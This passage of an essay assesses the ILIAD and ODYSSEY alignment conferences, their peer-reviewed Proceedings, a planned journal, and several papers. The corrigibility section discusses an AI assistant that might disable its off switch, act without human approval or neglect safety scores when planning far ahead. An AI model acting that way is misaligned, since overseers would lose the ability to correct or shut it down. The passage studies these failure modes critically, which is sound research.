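Riechers led the track on computational mechanics, a specialist programme within the open format. The other announced speakers included Crutchfield, who had developed the mathematics, and Shai, who, like Riechers, was using it in alignment research.

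The basic calculation in this field can be done by hand. Suppose a source repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then the result of a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. A listener who knows the cycle but not the source's current position in it gives each of the three steps a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is 1. The first step cannot have produced it, and the second step is twice as likely as the coin toss to have done so. The listener now gives a probability of 2/3 to the coin toss coming next and 1/3 to the cycle starting again. The chance that the next symbol is 1 is therefore 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/3. If it is 1, the coin toss must have produced it, so the listener knows that a 0 comes next.

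The listener's probabilities change with each symbol even though the rule behind the source stays the same. A physicist or mathematician does not need to accept any view about the danger from AI to follow the calculation or to criticise the claim that transformers track such probabilities. Gietelink Oldenziel had hoped to attract academics with this kind of problem. Crutchfield appears on the 2024 and April 2025 lists, which is consistent with that hope, but one eminent guest cannot show how well the approach worked for academics in general.

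Outside the tracks, participants could propose almost anything. One applicant, commenting on *Announcing ILIAD*, considered running panels on making citrus soda but left the idea out of the application because it seemed out of scope. Much of an unconference's content depends on who attends and what they feel like leading, so the advertised tracks may describe only part of what people did.

The ODYSSEY website later called that meeting a "multi-track conference", which suggests that several sessions ran at once, even without the named tracks of 2024, and that participants could not attend them all. The organisers aimed to complete reviews within two months of the 25 June deadline. The conference opened on the last day of that period, so they could announce the featured talks in advance only if reviewers finished sooner.

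At Carnegie Mellon in 2025, everyone could continue discussions outside the planned sessions over lunch and dinner each day. *Research Reflections* suggests that this mattered, since it describes one talk and then mostly conversations, including an exchange with Garrabrant after the talk. A published timetable or a video of the talk would miss that exchange, and it is not clear that any video exists. A reader who expected to miss the meeting asked under the call for applications whether the organisers would record the sessions, but nobody answered in the thread.

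## Papers reviewed for the Proceedings of ILIAD

The Proceedings of ILIAD are the easiest output of these meetings to count. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel started them to bring academics and alignment researchers closer together. Academics accused alignment researchers of neglecting earlier research, of hubris and of not engaging with their strongest critics. Alignment researchers thought academics could not abandon failed approaches, cared too much about the trappings of scholarship and were reluctant to criticise misleading work in public.

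Many of these complaints are about criticism. Alignment writers get too little from experts, and academics tend to keep theirs private. A good journal makes at least one qualified person read a manuscript carefully, but this can take months, and readers usually learn only that the paper was accepted. On a good forum, the most interested people respond within hours, but they may not be experts, and a post that interests nobody gets no review. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel treated researchers' time as the scarce resource, so they wanted reviewers to read papers that suited them and to write something useful to later readers.

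### The first issue

The first issue came out in April 2025 and contained nine workshop papers from the 2024 conference. The editors said it took more than eight months, which they called silly. They thought two months should be the maximum, especially if powerful AI might arrive soon.

The editors had asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random. This spread the work evenly, but people often reviewed papers outside their expertise. If the submissions had come equally from the four research programmes with their own tracks in 2024, only about a quarter of the reviews would have gone to someone from the same programme. The editors also struggled to apply a consistent standard. Random assignment probably made this harder, because someone from another field can check a proof but may not know whether the result is new. The editors had little experience of running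 reviews, and they found the work onerous because it was not their main job.

The people who chose the papers had worried mainly about getting too few submissions, but they received enough and thought the overall quality was good. In their account, they did not name the nine papers or say how many they had rejected. They put the size of the Proceedings at about 25 submissions. If they meant the first issue, they accepted roughly a third, but they may have meant the number they expected for the second.

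### The review process planned for ODYSSEY

The editors kept peer review for the second issue but changed almost everything about how it worked. They described the more unusual parts of the new process as tentative.

Authors could submit a manuscript in any format, even Microsoft Word, and the editors would format it for the web only if they accepted it. They would post each manuscript publicly during review. Anyone could then send the editors an unsolicited review, which they would use if it was constructive, so experts unknown to the editors could take part. Posting manuscripts publicly would also let readers work out which ones were rejected, which might deter some authors from submitting.

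The reviewers would be anonymous at first. Each would write a report without seeing the others, so that nobody copied a colleague's opinion. They would then read one another's reports and the authors' replies, and discuss the paper with the authors and the editor. The editors kept this discussion private because they thought people would be more honest and constructive without an audience.

If the editor accepted the paper, one reviewer would write a "reviewer abstract" to appear beside the authors' own. The editors asked for the abstract the reviewer would have liked to read before starting the paper. It could use text from any of the reviews. The authors had to accept it, and each reviewer could decide whether to sign it. Readers would get some of the reviewers' insight without following the whole argument.

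The editors offered about $200 for a useful review, about $400 for an unusually good one and another $100 for writing the reviewer abstract. Unsolicited reviews could also earn money. The editors promised to pay the same for negative reviews as for positive ones, so reviewers had no financial reason to review a paper favorably, but they did have a reason to please the editor, who judged how useful each review was.

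### How the ODYSSEY reviews went

Riedel went on to manage a planned journal called *Alignment* with Dan MacKinlay. In 2026 its team described the ODYSSEY reviews as part of the plans for the journal. Each paper had about 2.5 reviews at an average of $300 per review, plus $100 for the reviewer abstract, or about $850 per paper. For 25 papers that would be roughly $21,000, about a tenth of the Good Ventures grant for the conference. The $300 average may be an estimate, because the team had not yet paid the reviewers when it published these figures.

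The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer follow-up questions after the conference. The team wondered whether it should have tied payment to the speed or quality of the whole conversation. It also recognised that the conference deadlines could explain the prompt first reports. Every reviewer at ODYSSEY had both a deadline and an offer of payment, so it isn't possible to separate their effects. The team had not surveyed participants about the payments.

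The slow replies suggest that at least some papers missed the two-month target. The two months ended the day the conference opened, so any discussion after the conference came too late, although the editors may have made provisional decisions in time. The team did not report the average review time or how many papers were submitted and accepted.

The team was pleased with the reviewer abstracts. It had worried that authors would fight with reviewers over the wording, but there was very little conflict. It published three examples to show what the format could do. It presumably chose good ones, so the typical reviewer abstract may add less.

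### When random neural networks behave like random functions

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) is one of these papers. The conjecture comes from the Alignment Research Center and concerns a basic question about interpretability, which is whether a system with a very unlikely property must have a reason for it that someone could write down and check.

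The original version uses random reversible circuits, which turn strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits without giving two inputs the same output. The unlikely property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. When n is 5, for example, 1,024 inputs end in five zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of these has a 1 in 32 chance of producing an output that also ends in five zeros. About 32 of them should do so, and the chance that none does is less than one in a hundred trillion.

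Someone could check for the property by trying every relevant input, but the number of inputs quadruples each time n increases by one. The conjecture is that a fast program can check explanations instead, accepting at least one for every circuit that has the property and none for 99 per cent of random circuits. Far fewer than 1 per cent of circuits have the property, so the program can wrongly accept explanations for some that lack it. If the conjecture is true, this would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves a structure that interpretability researchers can find. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and Dunbar and Aaronson would expect to find them inside AI models as well.

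They want to ask the same question about neural networks. This requires random networks whose outputs for different inputs are almost independent, because otherwise a property that looks rare might not be. They show that this independence depends on the activation function, the function each neuron applies to its total input. In very wide networks with suitably scaled random weights, the outputs become nearly independent as depth increases if and only if the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard normal input.

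The heart of the argument needs only a power series. Take two inputs, and let k be the correlation between the values they produce at one layer. The correlation at the next layer is

c₀ + c₁k + c₂k² + c₃k³ + …

The coefficients depend on the activation function, are never negative, and add up to 1. The first, c₀, is the square of the function's average value divided by the average of its square. If the function averages zero, c₀ is zero. In that case, when k lies between 0 and 1, the higher powers of k are smaller than k, so the new correlation is smaller than the old one. Negative correlations shrink towards zero in the same way. But if c₀ is positive, two uncorrelated inputs become correlated one layer later, so the correlation cannot settle at zero.

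ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so its average output is positive, about 0.40. If two inputs start with a correlation of 0.50, the formula gives 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 over the next three layers. Subtracting the average from ReLU makes c₀ zero, and the correlations then fall to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29. Tanh needs no adjustment because it is symmetrical about zero.

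Dunbar and Aaronson then suggest a neural version of the unlikely property, in which no input from a chosen set produces an output whose numbers are all negative. They propose these networks as a good place to test the conjecture but do not prove it. Their theorem covers networks with random weights, not the trained models people want to understand. For most activation functions, the width also has to grow exponentially with the depth, and the calculation relies on a standard approximation that ignores some small effects of finite width.

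The anonymous reviewer called the theorem "a fairly straightforward extension of known results" but thought it useful. Neither point appears in the abstract. The reviewer also said the new conjecture would give interpretability researchers a concrete goal, because a full explanation of how a network works ought to explain surprising properties like this one.

The paper also appeared as a preprint in October 2025, about six weeks after the conference ended. The Proceedings allowed both preprints and later submission to a journal.

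### Decision theory and scaling laws

The second example is Demski's paper on updateless decision theory. An agent that uses this theory chooses a plan for every situation in advance and sticks to it, even when an observation might tempt it to reconsider. For example, suppose a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him once they reach town. A traveller who decides afresh in town has no reason to pay, so the driver leaves him behind. While still in the desert, this traveller would like to change how he makes decisions. An updateless traveller doesn't need to, because he plans to pay from the start.

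A decision theory is reflectively consistent if an agent using it would choose to keep it. An earlier paper proved that updateless decision theory is reflectively consistent, but only under strong assumptions. Demski lets an agent communicate with itself at other times as an alternative to rewriting itself. He proves that, in certain kinds of decision problem, an agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers self-modification. He also gives conditions under which this trust is self-fulfilling.

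These results apply to problems that Demski defines as fair. Fining an agent for the programming language it was written in, for example, would be unfair because the language has nothing to do with the agent's decisions. Daniel Herrmann, who reviewed the paper and appears to have led the agent foundations track in 2024, thought this definition might matter more than the theorems. People who disagree about decision theories often judge them by standards that already favour one side, so an agreed set of fair problems could help.

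Herrmann warned that the formalism in the version published by the Alignment journal is dense, that the theorems rest on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic. The formalism also assumes that different instances of an agent can recognise one another and coordinate. It treats two copies that see different things as equivalent to one agent that might have seen either. This suits updateless theories better than their rivals, so the framework is poorly suited to comparing them neutrally. Demski acknowledged that he had designed it to prove results about the updateless theory. Herrmann's review gives newcomers to the debate much of the critical context they need.

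The third paper, *A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence*, examines why larger AI models do better at so many tasks. They might acquire skills that help with everything or simply learn more about each task. The paper models a predictor that divides a fixed capacity between circuits for particular tasks and general circuits, which help with all tasks but take up more capacity. Task frequencies follow a power law, so some tasks are far more common than others. When the predictor divides its capacity optimally, it uses only task-specific circuits up to a certain size. Beyond that size, it suddenly gives a large share of its capacity to general ones.

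Rif A. Saurous, who reviewed the paper, pointed out that the model does not include learning. It shows the best way to divide a given capacity, but leaves out training, data supply and computing power. The sudden change therefore occurs between models of different sizes and could not describe a single model during training. He added that the paper does not explain why so many general circuits appear at once, and that the realistic parameter values remain unclear. Without those values, the model cannot predict the size at which a real system would make the change.

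### What the number of papers shows

Drafts were due two months before ODYSSEY opened, so the research in a paper submitted on time cannot have come from conversations there. Previously published papers were also eligible, so even the call for submissions may have had little influence on a paper. For example, Aaronson's Open Philanthropy grant for work on computational complexity and alignment supported his paper.

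The meetings could still have contributed in other ways. A deadline may have led someone to finish a draft, reviewers may have caught an error, and a featured talk may have brought the work to people who would otherwise have missed it. Counting papers does not measure these effects. Comparing the submitted manuscripts with the final versions would show how much the reviews changed, and asking the authors whether they would have written the papers anyway would test the effect of the deadline.

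The number of papers is also an incomplete measure of what the conference achieved. Nine papers from a conference of about 120 people is one for every 13 participants, but many may have come with no intention of submitting anything. A conversation that persuades a researcher to drop a bad idea can be worth more than a paper, but it doesn't appear in the Proceedings. The nine papers do show that researchers in this area had enough work to fill a small publication and were willing to send it to an untested one, which the editors had not been sure of.

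### A journal called *Alignment*

Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel had said that success with the Proceedings might lead to a permanent journal. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) announced one in *Experimental Infrastructure for Foundational Alignment Research*. In the discussion that followed, a team member called the ILIAD conferences a precursor to the journal, mainly because they had experimented with paying reviewers.

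The journal will focus at first on conceptual and theoretical research, including theories of agents, formal proofs of safety, scalable oversight and the theory behind interpretability, along with experiments that inform any of these. MacKinlay and Riedel want careful work that needs closer scrutiny than a blog post gets but would be hard to get accepted at a machine-learning conference, perhaps because it does not improve a benchmark score.

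One reader argued that the central questions in alignment are philosophical and asked whether the journal would take speculative philosophy. The reply was sympathetic but cautious, on the grounds that a new technical journal could suffer from seeming even slightly soft, and that it can review a field well only if it has a good editor for that field. Another reader objected to the name, since much of the theory is meant to help with alignment eventually but is not about alignment. A third thought the announcement would put off ordinary academics because phrases such as "key bets" and "counterfactually positive impact" assumed the outlook of LessWrong. The project was meant to join the two communities, and the team agreed to use more conventional language.

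The initial advisory board has a wider range of backgrounds. Its members are Aaronson, a complexity theorist; Marcus Hutter, who developed AIXI; Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute; and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind.

The journal keeps the reviewer abstract and changes many of the terms:

| | Proceedings of ODYSSEY | *Alignment*, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | One main deadline | At any time |
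| Payment for a review | $200–$400 | Roughly $500–$2,000 |
| Reviewers' names | Published if they choose to sign | Published by default on acceptance |
| Same paper in another journal | Allowed | Not allowed, except as a preprint |

Under one possible scale, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, and excellent work would double that amount. The reviewer would also earn $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early with the abstract, would earn $1,500. The Alignment journal team considers an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable because it estimates that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

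The team acknowledges that editors might favour their friends, reviewers might argue about what their work was worth, and other academics might see the payments as a way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. Some of the people best placed to review cannot accept payment, including most staff of the UK AI Security Institute and foreign students on certain visas. They could send the money to a charity instead, but the team admits this is a weaker incentive. Paying by the page also gives editors on a budget a reason to prefer short papers. The team doesn't mind this much, since long papers take more of a reviewer's time.

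### Using AI in the review process

In a later post, the Alignment journal team said its top priority for language models is finding reviewers. Existing software often uses citations to estimate whether two researchers work on similar topics, so it treats two groups as unrelated if they study the same problem under different names and don't cite each other. A language model might detect the similarity from the content of their work. This is useful for a journal that wants to draw in people from other fields, and a bad suggestion does little harm because the editor can ignore it.

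The team also wants an AI system to check new submissions for errors before reviewers see them. At first it would only inform the editor. If it proved reliable, it could return a paper to its authors with an explanation, and they could resubmit after considering the criticism and fixing any real problems. Reviewers may use AI tools freely if they disclose it and take responsibility for what they write. The journal may also give them an AI-written review, but only after they submit their first report, so that it doesn't shape their initial opinion.

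The best evidence for these plans comes from AAAI, a large AI conference, which gave each of 22,977 papers an AI-written review for its 2026 meeting. In a survey afterwards, authors and conference reviewers rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with the biggest advantage in finding technical errors. Only 13.8 per cent of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation. The most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Reviewing conceptual work on alignment depends heavily on that judgement, since the work often has no benchmark results. The team's plan to use AI mainly for catching checkable errors and finding experts fits this evidence well.

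MacKinlay and Riedel expected to take submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. They had funding for the first year and hoped to eventually publish papers about a month after submission. In April the team was still looking for founding editors and had not decided on an acceptance rate or acceptance criteria.

### Why the team chose a journal over a conference

The Alignment journal team says that some workshops support excellent alignment research, but that workshops filter poorly for quality, cost a lot to attend and do not provide the formal publications that help an academic career. It adds that workshop papers are seldom useful for explaining the risks of AI to the public, because peer-reviewed research carries more weight there.

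ILIAD avoids part of this criticism because tickets are free, although travel is not, and the Proceedings give papers more scrutiny than many workshops do. The point about careers is harder to answer, because a paper in the Proceedings does not count as the final published version and a young academic still needs to publish it elsewhere. *Alignment* would solve this by publishing the final version itself, but authors could not then publish it in a better-known journal. Its team accepts that this may put off people wary of a new venue. As a compromise, the team may allow substantially extended versions of conference papers.

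The team also decided against running a conference. It did not want authors to wait for a yearly deadline, and it hoped to recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields who might never attend an alignment meeting. Organising an event would also take effort away from reviewing papers. Without a conference, though, everyone has less reason to finish on time. The team expects payments and regular awards to make up for this, but reviewers at ODYSSEY had been offered payment too, and they slowed down once the conference was over.

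## Results and collaborations traced to the meetings

Some research began at a meeting, for example in a conversation that gave somebody the idea. A weaker connection is that the author presented the work at a meeting or wrote it for the Proceedings, but may have done most of the thinking earlier. The weakest is that the author once attended. These connections support different claims about what the meeting achieved, so they need to be counted separately.

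Only one known paper has an author who traces it to a conversation at one of these meetings. Researchers presented or submitted at least 14 others. Nine are the workshop papers that Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel released from the 2024 ILIAD. The rest are from ODYSSEY: Sam Eisenstat's paper on concepts, the papers on wide neural networks and scaling laws, and two papers that Aran Nayebi presented in a talk.

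| Connection to a meeting | Papers found |
|---|---|
| Began there | 1 |
| Presented there or written for it | at least 14 |
| Author attended, with no other link | no useful count |

Counting work on the basis of attendance alone would mean listing the publications of well over a hundred researchers. Steve Petersen, for instance, attended ODYSSEY and has his own theory of abstraction, but there is no evidence that the conference affected it.

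No paper in the table comes from the 2023 or 2026 Agent Foundations conferences or from AENEID. The organisers scheduled AENEID for August 2026, so research that began there would probably not be public by early October.

### What missing acknowledgements show

A brief search of preprints found none that thanked ILIAD, ODYSSEY, AENEID or an Agent Foundations conference in their acknowledgements, although papers in this field do sometimes thank meetings. For example, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* mentions a 2024 workshop in Rio de Janeiro and the closing retreat of a 2023 summer fellowship run by PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), where people commented on an early version of the paper.

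The lack of similar notes for ILIAD is weak evidence that it had no effect. If a conference influenced ten papers, and for each one there was a one in ten chance that the author thanked the conference and a searcher found the note, the chance of finding no notes would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. For 30 papers, it would be about 4 per cent. The one in ten is a guess, but if it is roughly right, an empty search is quite compatible with a modest effect and less compatible with a large one.

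People also tend to thank the person they talked to rather than the event. If a conversation persuades someone to abandon a project, there is no paper in which to thank anyone. Only one paper is known to have begun at a meeting, and that link could easily have gone unnoticed, because the evidence for it is in an essay the paper's author wrote months later.

### A paper that began in Pittsburgh

Abram Demski, who wrote *Research Reflections*, got ideas from a discussion with Scott Garrabrant at Carnegie Mellon in March 2025 and developed them over the summer into his paper for ODYSSEY. That paper appears to be the one on updateless decision theory that Daniel Herrmann reviewed.

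While writing it, Demski found a use for two of Garrabrant's older ideas that he had previously only admired. A Cartesian frame represents an agent as a table. The rows are the agent's options, the columns are the ways the environment could be, and each cell is the resulting world. A finite factored set breaks a collection of possible worlds into independent factors, much as two coordinates describe a point on a map. Demski borrowed from the second idea by treating a random variable as a way of sorting possible worlds into groups. For example, whether a die lands odd or even sorts its six faces into two groups of three.

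It is unclear how much the conference contributed to the paper. Demski and Garrabrant were already colleagues and might have had the same conversation elsewhere a month later. Demski later thought it was not so different from their earlier conversations, but it felt more concrete and affected his research in a way the others had not. The paper was also not quite a collaboration. Garrabrant has since explained that he meant something significantly different, so the paper is partly the result of a misunderstanding. Demski remains interested in both versions of the idea.

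Demski's continuing contact with Cole Wyeth is the only other working relationship that a participant links to one of these meetings. The two have no known joint paper.

Eisenstat's paper, *Condensation*, probably depended less on a meeting. He wrote it for ODYSSEY, but he had been thinking about the nature of concepts for several years, so the conference may have given him little more than a reason to write. The mathematics extends John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds tend to divide the world into many of the same concepts. Eisenstat disagrees with some of Wentworth's philosophy, but Demski considers the paper a leap forward for Wentworth's programme.

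Demski would now like to redo his work in Eisenstat's formalism, which he thinks handles random variables better. He hopes a single framework could then both describe agents and explain why an agent might prefer one set of concepts to another. Petersen wanted to combine theories of abstraction, including Eisenstat's, Wentworth's and one by the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

This is some of the contact between approaches that ILIAD's organisers wanted, but so far it consists of plans. The people involved all work on closely related questions about agents and concepts, so their enthusiasm is poor evidence that ILIAD brought together more distant programmes, such as agent foundations and singular learning theory.

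### How much communication alignment takes

Nayebi, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon, gave a long talk at ODYSSEY about two connected papers. One of them, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. A person and a robot have M tasks, each with a finite number of possible states and a function that gives each state a value between 0 and 1. The two start with their own probabilities for the states, exchange messages and update. They agree on a task when their estimates of its expected value differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ. The framework also covers larger groups of N agents.

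Nayebi builds on a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann. If two rational people start with the same probabilities and each knows the other's current opinion, knows that the other knows, and so on, their opinions must match. Scott Aaronson later showed that two such people can reach approximate agreement after a number of messages of order 1/(δε²), however many states there are. Nayebi drops the assumption of shared starting probabilities, since nobody can expect an AI system to share them with everyone it works for. He proves that fully rational agents with unlimited computing power will still agree on all their tasks, after a number of messages of order

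MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

Here D is the number of states in the largest task. For one task and two agents this becomes D + 1/(ε²δ²), so the number of states now matters. A task described by 30 yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰ states, about a billion, and each additional fact doubles the total.

The formula is an upper bound, meaning that this many messages are enough. Showing that alignment is hard also requires lower bounds. In the worst case, the agents must exchange at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, whatever method they use. With further assumptions about how they communicate, this minimum also rises in proportion to D. It can rise exponentially with D if the agents have limited computing power, learn by sampling and need to agree about rare events. Nayebi concludes that aligning AI to all human values is intractable and that designers should pick a small set of values.

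The mathematics supports a more limited conclusion, because the minimum communication required by any method grows only in proportion to the number of values. That amount is prohibitive only if there are a vast number of values, such as a separate one for every state of the world. The framework does assume that the agents are rational and want to agree, which makes their task easier and so strengthens the lower bounds. But agreement about values is not enough for safety, because a system could know exactly what a person wants and act against it.

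One critic suggested that developers could supply most of the required information during pretraining, when a language model learns from a huge quantity of text. If human values are almost entirely deducible from that text, the developer would only need to point the model to them. Nayebi replied that choosing the right pointer already requires distinguishing all the possibilities, so the lower bound still applies. The critic accepted this but estimated that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10¹⁵ bits, and argued that some bits are much easier to supply than others. The critic's argument doesn't affect the theorem, but it weakens the practical advice to keep the set of values small.

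### A formal guarantee of corrigibility

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi proposes a small set of values for making a system corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. He starts from five requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. The agent must shut down when asked, let people use its off switch, not try to get itself switched off, create only successors that obey the same rules, and otherwise do its job.

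Nayebi first considers environments with a shutdown action worth nothing, an action that permanently replaces the agent's rewards with a large constant, and disasters that the reward function mistakenly scores as good. He shows that no single reward function meets all five requirements in every such environment. He chose these environments to be difficult, so the result does not show that a single reward must fail in ordinary use.

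His alternative gives the assistant five scores, in order of priority:

- **Deference:** 1 for waiting for a person's decision, and −1 for acting without it or shutting itself down
- **Switch access:** a penalty for changing how likely the off switch is to work
- **Truthfulness:** 1 if every message is true, and −1 otherwise
- **Caution:** a penalty for changing how achievable a range of other goals is, as a way to discourage irreversible side effects
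- **Usefulness:** how well the task goes

In the simplest version of his model, the assistant and a person each see part of a situation. The assistant can act immediately (which disables the switch), shut itself off, or wait. If it waits, the person either lets it act or turns it off.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the scores, with weights far enough apart that a lower priority cannot override a higher one. If usefulness ranges from −1 to 1 and any irreversible side effect gets the worst caution score, −1, then weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Acting without permission lowers the deference score from 1 to −1, which takes 14 points off the total. It also disables the switch, so the assistant gains nothing for switch access. The assistant could gain at most 13 points in return, with 8 for truthfulness, 3 for caution and 2 for usefulness, so it waits for permission.

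Nayebi proves that, for any weights that meet his conditions, the best policy always waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, and is as useful as it can be within those limits. This holds whatever the person knows, and even if they make mistakes. The theorem does not cover the requirement about successors, because there are none in a single round.

The result follows fairly directly from the scores, since the assistant earns its largest reward for waiting. Most of the difficulty is therefore in measuring the scores. The choice of goals for the caution score also matters. When a reader asked whether the design could include a rule against killing all humans, Nayebi answered that developers could add it to those goals.

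An obedient assistant can still do harm if its overseer approves bad actions. Nayebi proves that the expected value of the task is not negative if the overseer always turns the assistant off when stopping has a higher expected value than acting, and if immediate shutdown is not harmful on average.

### How far the guarantee extends

A real assistant would have to learn the scores and would make mistakes. For a single round, Nayebi proves that the probability of failure is at most

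C × (planning error + 4 × scoring error)

where C is larger when the weights leave smaller safety margins. With the weights above, C is 7/3, so a failure rate below 1 per cent requires a combined error of about 0.004, on a total score that can be as high as 12. Nayebi's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is a kind of average, but the theorem as stated uses the largest scoring error in any situation. This is a demanding standard, because a trained model can do well on average and still be badly wrong in an unusual case.

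For longer interactions, Nayebi makes every successor inherit the five scores and discounts future rewards by a factor γ for each round of delay. The guarantee then requires every safety margin to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is the sum of the weights if usefulness ranges from −1 to 1. This is restrictive because the smallest margin is less than the weight on caution, while S is more than four times that weight, since three of the other weights are larger. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9. A reward one round away then counts less than a ninth as much as an immediate one, and a reward two rounds away counts less than 1/81 as much.

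The bound on failure also grows very quickly with the number of rounds. If γ is 1/10, the bound for ten rounds is more than a billion times the bound for one. The real risk could be far lower, but the bound guarantees nothing useful unless the errors are minuscule. Nayebi's bound on gradual loss of control is weak as well. On his scale from 0 to 1 for loss of control, he can show only that the probability of getting close to 1 over ten rounds is no more than about 95 per cent, even if the assistant never lies, acts without approval or takes an irreversible step.

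The claim of net benefit over several rounds also has a problem. As printed, the formula is informative only if the expected usefulness in every safe situation is at least the highest value it can take, and then the permitted error is zero. Nayebi may be able to repair this, but for now his argument for net benefit is convincing only for a single round.

A critic raised the related worry that an agent planning far ahead can nearly always improve its chances on its top priority a little more, so it may never pursue the others. Nayebi answered that the four safety scores cover only the current step, and that only usefulness depends on the distant future. The critic agreed that the formalism works this way, but thought the challenge was to build a real AI that is short-sighted about safety in the required sense. The condition on γ is even stricter, because it makes the assistant short-sighted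 about its task too.

Nayebi also considers agents that an attacker has altered. No program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever misbehave. Such a program would solve the halting problem, since someone could build an agent that misbehaves only if a chosen program stops. Nayebi therefore recommends repeated checks over a limited number of steps. He acknowledges that current measures of truthfulness and side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens and would need to be extended to agents that use tools for hours.

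### What ODYSSEY contributed to Nayebi's work

Nayebi's main results predate ODYSSEY, which opened on 25 August 2025. He posted the paper on barriers in February and the one on corrigibility in July. The conference gave him an audience with relevant expertise, and there is a recording for people who did not attend. He may have improved the papers afterwards, since both were due to appear at AAAI in January 2026. Comparing the versions from before and after the conference would help to test this, although he would still have to say what prompted any changes.

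There is little evidence that Nayebi's work came out of the meetings. His argument for net benefit relies on a paper by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, and Everitt led a track at the first ILIAD, but the paper was published in 2023, before that meeting. Nayebi works at the university that hosts the Agent Foundations conferences, but there is no sign that he attended one. He has thanked Aaronson, Shafi Goldwasser and others for discussions, and the UK AI Security Institute and others for funding, without naming a meeting.

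### From a conference to an organisation

The most visible result of the meetings may be the organization Iliad. In 2024 Iliad was the name of a conference. By 2026 Iliad called itself "an umbrella organization for applied math for AI alignment" and also ran the Agent Foundations conferences.

Part of this growth came through PIBBSS, which ran a pilot research residency with Iliad. Iliad's *Announcement* says the pilot evolved into two programmes, the Iliad Intensive course and the Iliad Fellowship. The Fellowship offers three months of mentored research, and participants who do well in the Intensive can earn a place on it. Iliad ran the summer 2026 Fellowship with PIBBSS, now called PrincInt.

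Iliad expanded its teaching quickly. It first planned Intensives for April, June and August 2026, and Udell described the course as running every second month. Iliad later added monthly Intensives from September to November, and said it would select people for these programmes by their estimated mathematical strength. Gietelink Oldenziel also announced three new Fellowship cohorts, citing the number and quality of applicants and arguing that alignment needed new people soon because very powerful AI might be close.

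The conference probably helped by giving Iliad a reputation and a pool of possible teachers and students. Scheduling the August Intensive right after AENEID also let people attend both on one trip. But PIBBSS, Iliad's partner, already had a summer fellowship in 2023, a year before the first ILIAD, and Iliad may have learned as much from PIBBSS as from its own conference. Running more courses shows that Iliad can find students and funding, but it is too early to judge the programmes by their research.

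### Wentworth's praise and the reaction to it

Wentworth gave ILIAD its strongest praise in *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 essay criticizing the field as a whole. He compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his view, they work on problems that are easy to make progress on, whether or not those problems matter for human survival.

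Wentworth explained this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice tries to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, realises after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and leaves to work on governance. Bob studies debate between AI systems, produces some small results, feels he is making progress and keeps his funding. The field loses Alice and keeps Bob, even if her problem was more important. He also thought that many people flinch when they glimpse a hard problem, turn to an easier one and justify the choice later. He mostly blamed recruitment through student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, because few of the students had the technical background to see a way into the hard problems. He thought this took roughly the background of a physicist with a doctorate.

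ILIAD was his main example of a better group. He thought the people there mostly saw ways to approach the hard problems and many were making progress. He wanted a community of such people, largely separate from the existing field, and believed more dedicated venues could help it form.

Wentworth had led one of the conference's tracks, so he was not a neutral observer, and his evidence is only his impression of the people he met. Bob also feels that he is making progress, so researchers who see a way forward may have found one, as Alice has, or may be mistaken, as Bob is. Telling them apart would require an agreed test of progress on the hard problems, which Wentworth does not offer. The organisers did not share his low opinion of debate, Bob's subject, since they added it to ILIAD's topics a few months later.

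Other people connected with ILIAD disagreed about the essay. Gietelink Oldenziel was flattered by the praise but uncomfortable about ILIAD's place in what he saw as a culture war. He shared some of Wentworth's concerns, but he thought it unfair to dismiss all mainstream research and defended work on interpretability and debate. He feared that antagonising people would make it harder to win support for theory, and he expected any success in theory to come through contact with ordinary practical work.

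Adam Shai, a speaker in 2024, thought that critics of the mainstream had a duty to show they could do better. He argued that putting an idea into a model or an experiment helps convince other people and stops researchers from fooling themselves with beautiful philosophy. Vanessa Kosoy, another speaker, agreed that mainstream safety work is valuable but thought an additional researcher would do more good in theory, because far fewer people work on it. She believed prospects would be poor without significant progress in theory. She thought Wentworth could have softened his tone without losing much, though she saw value in stating harsh truths.

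One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* called the essay unhelpful on balance and said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, the mentoring programme. The reviewer considered most of the essay a complaint that other researchers have different tastes. Another reviewer found much of it insightful, but thought people could also do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem. Both reviews assess Wentworth's picture of the field, so they provide little evidence about what happened at ILIAD.

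### Whose accounts survive

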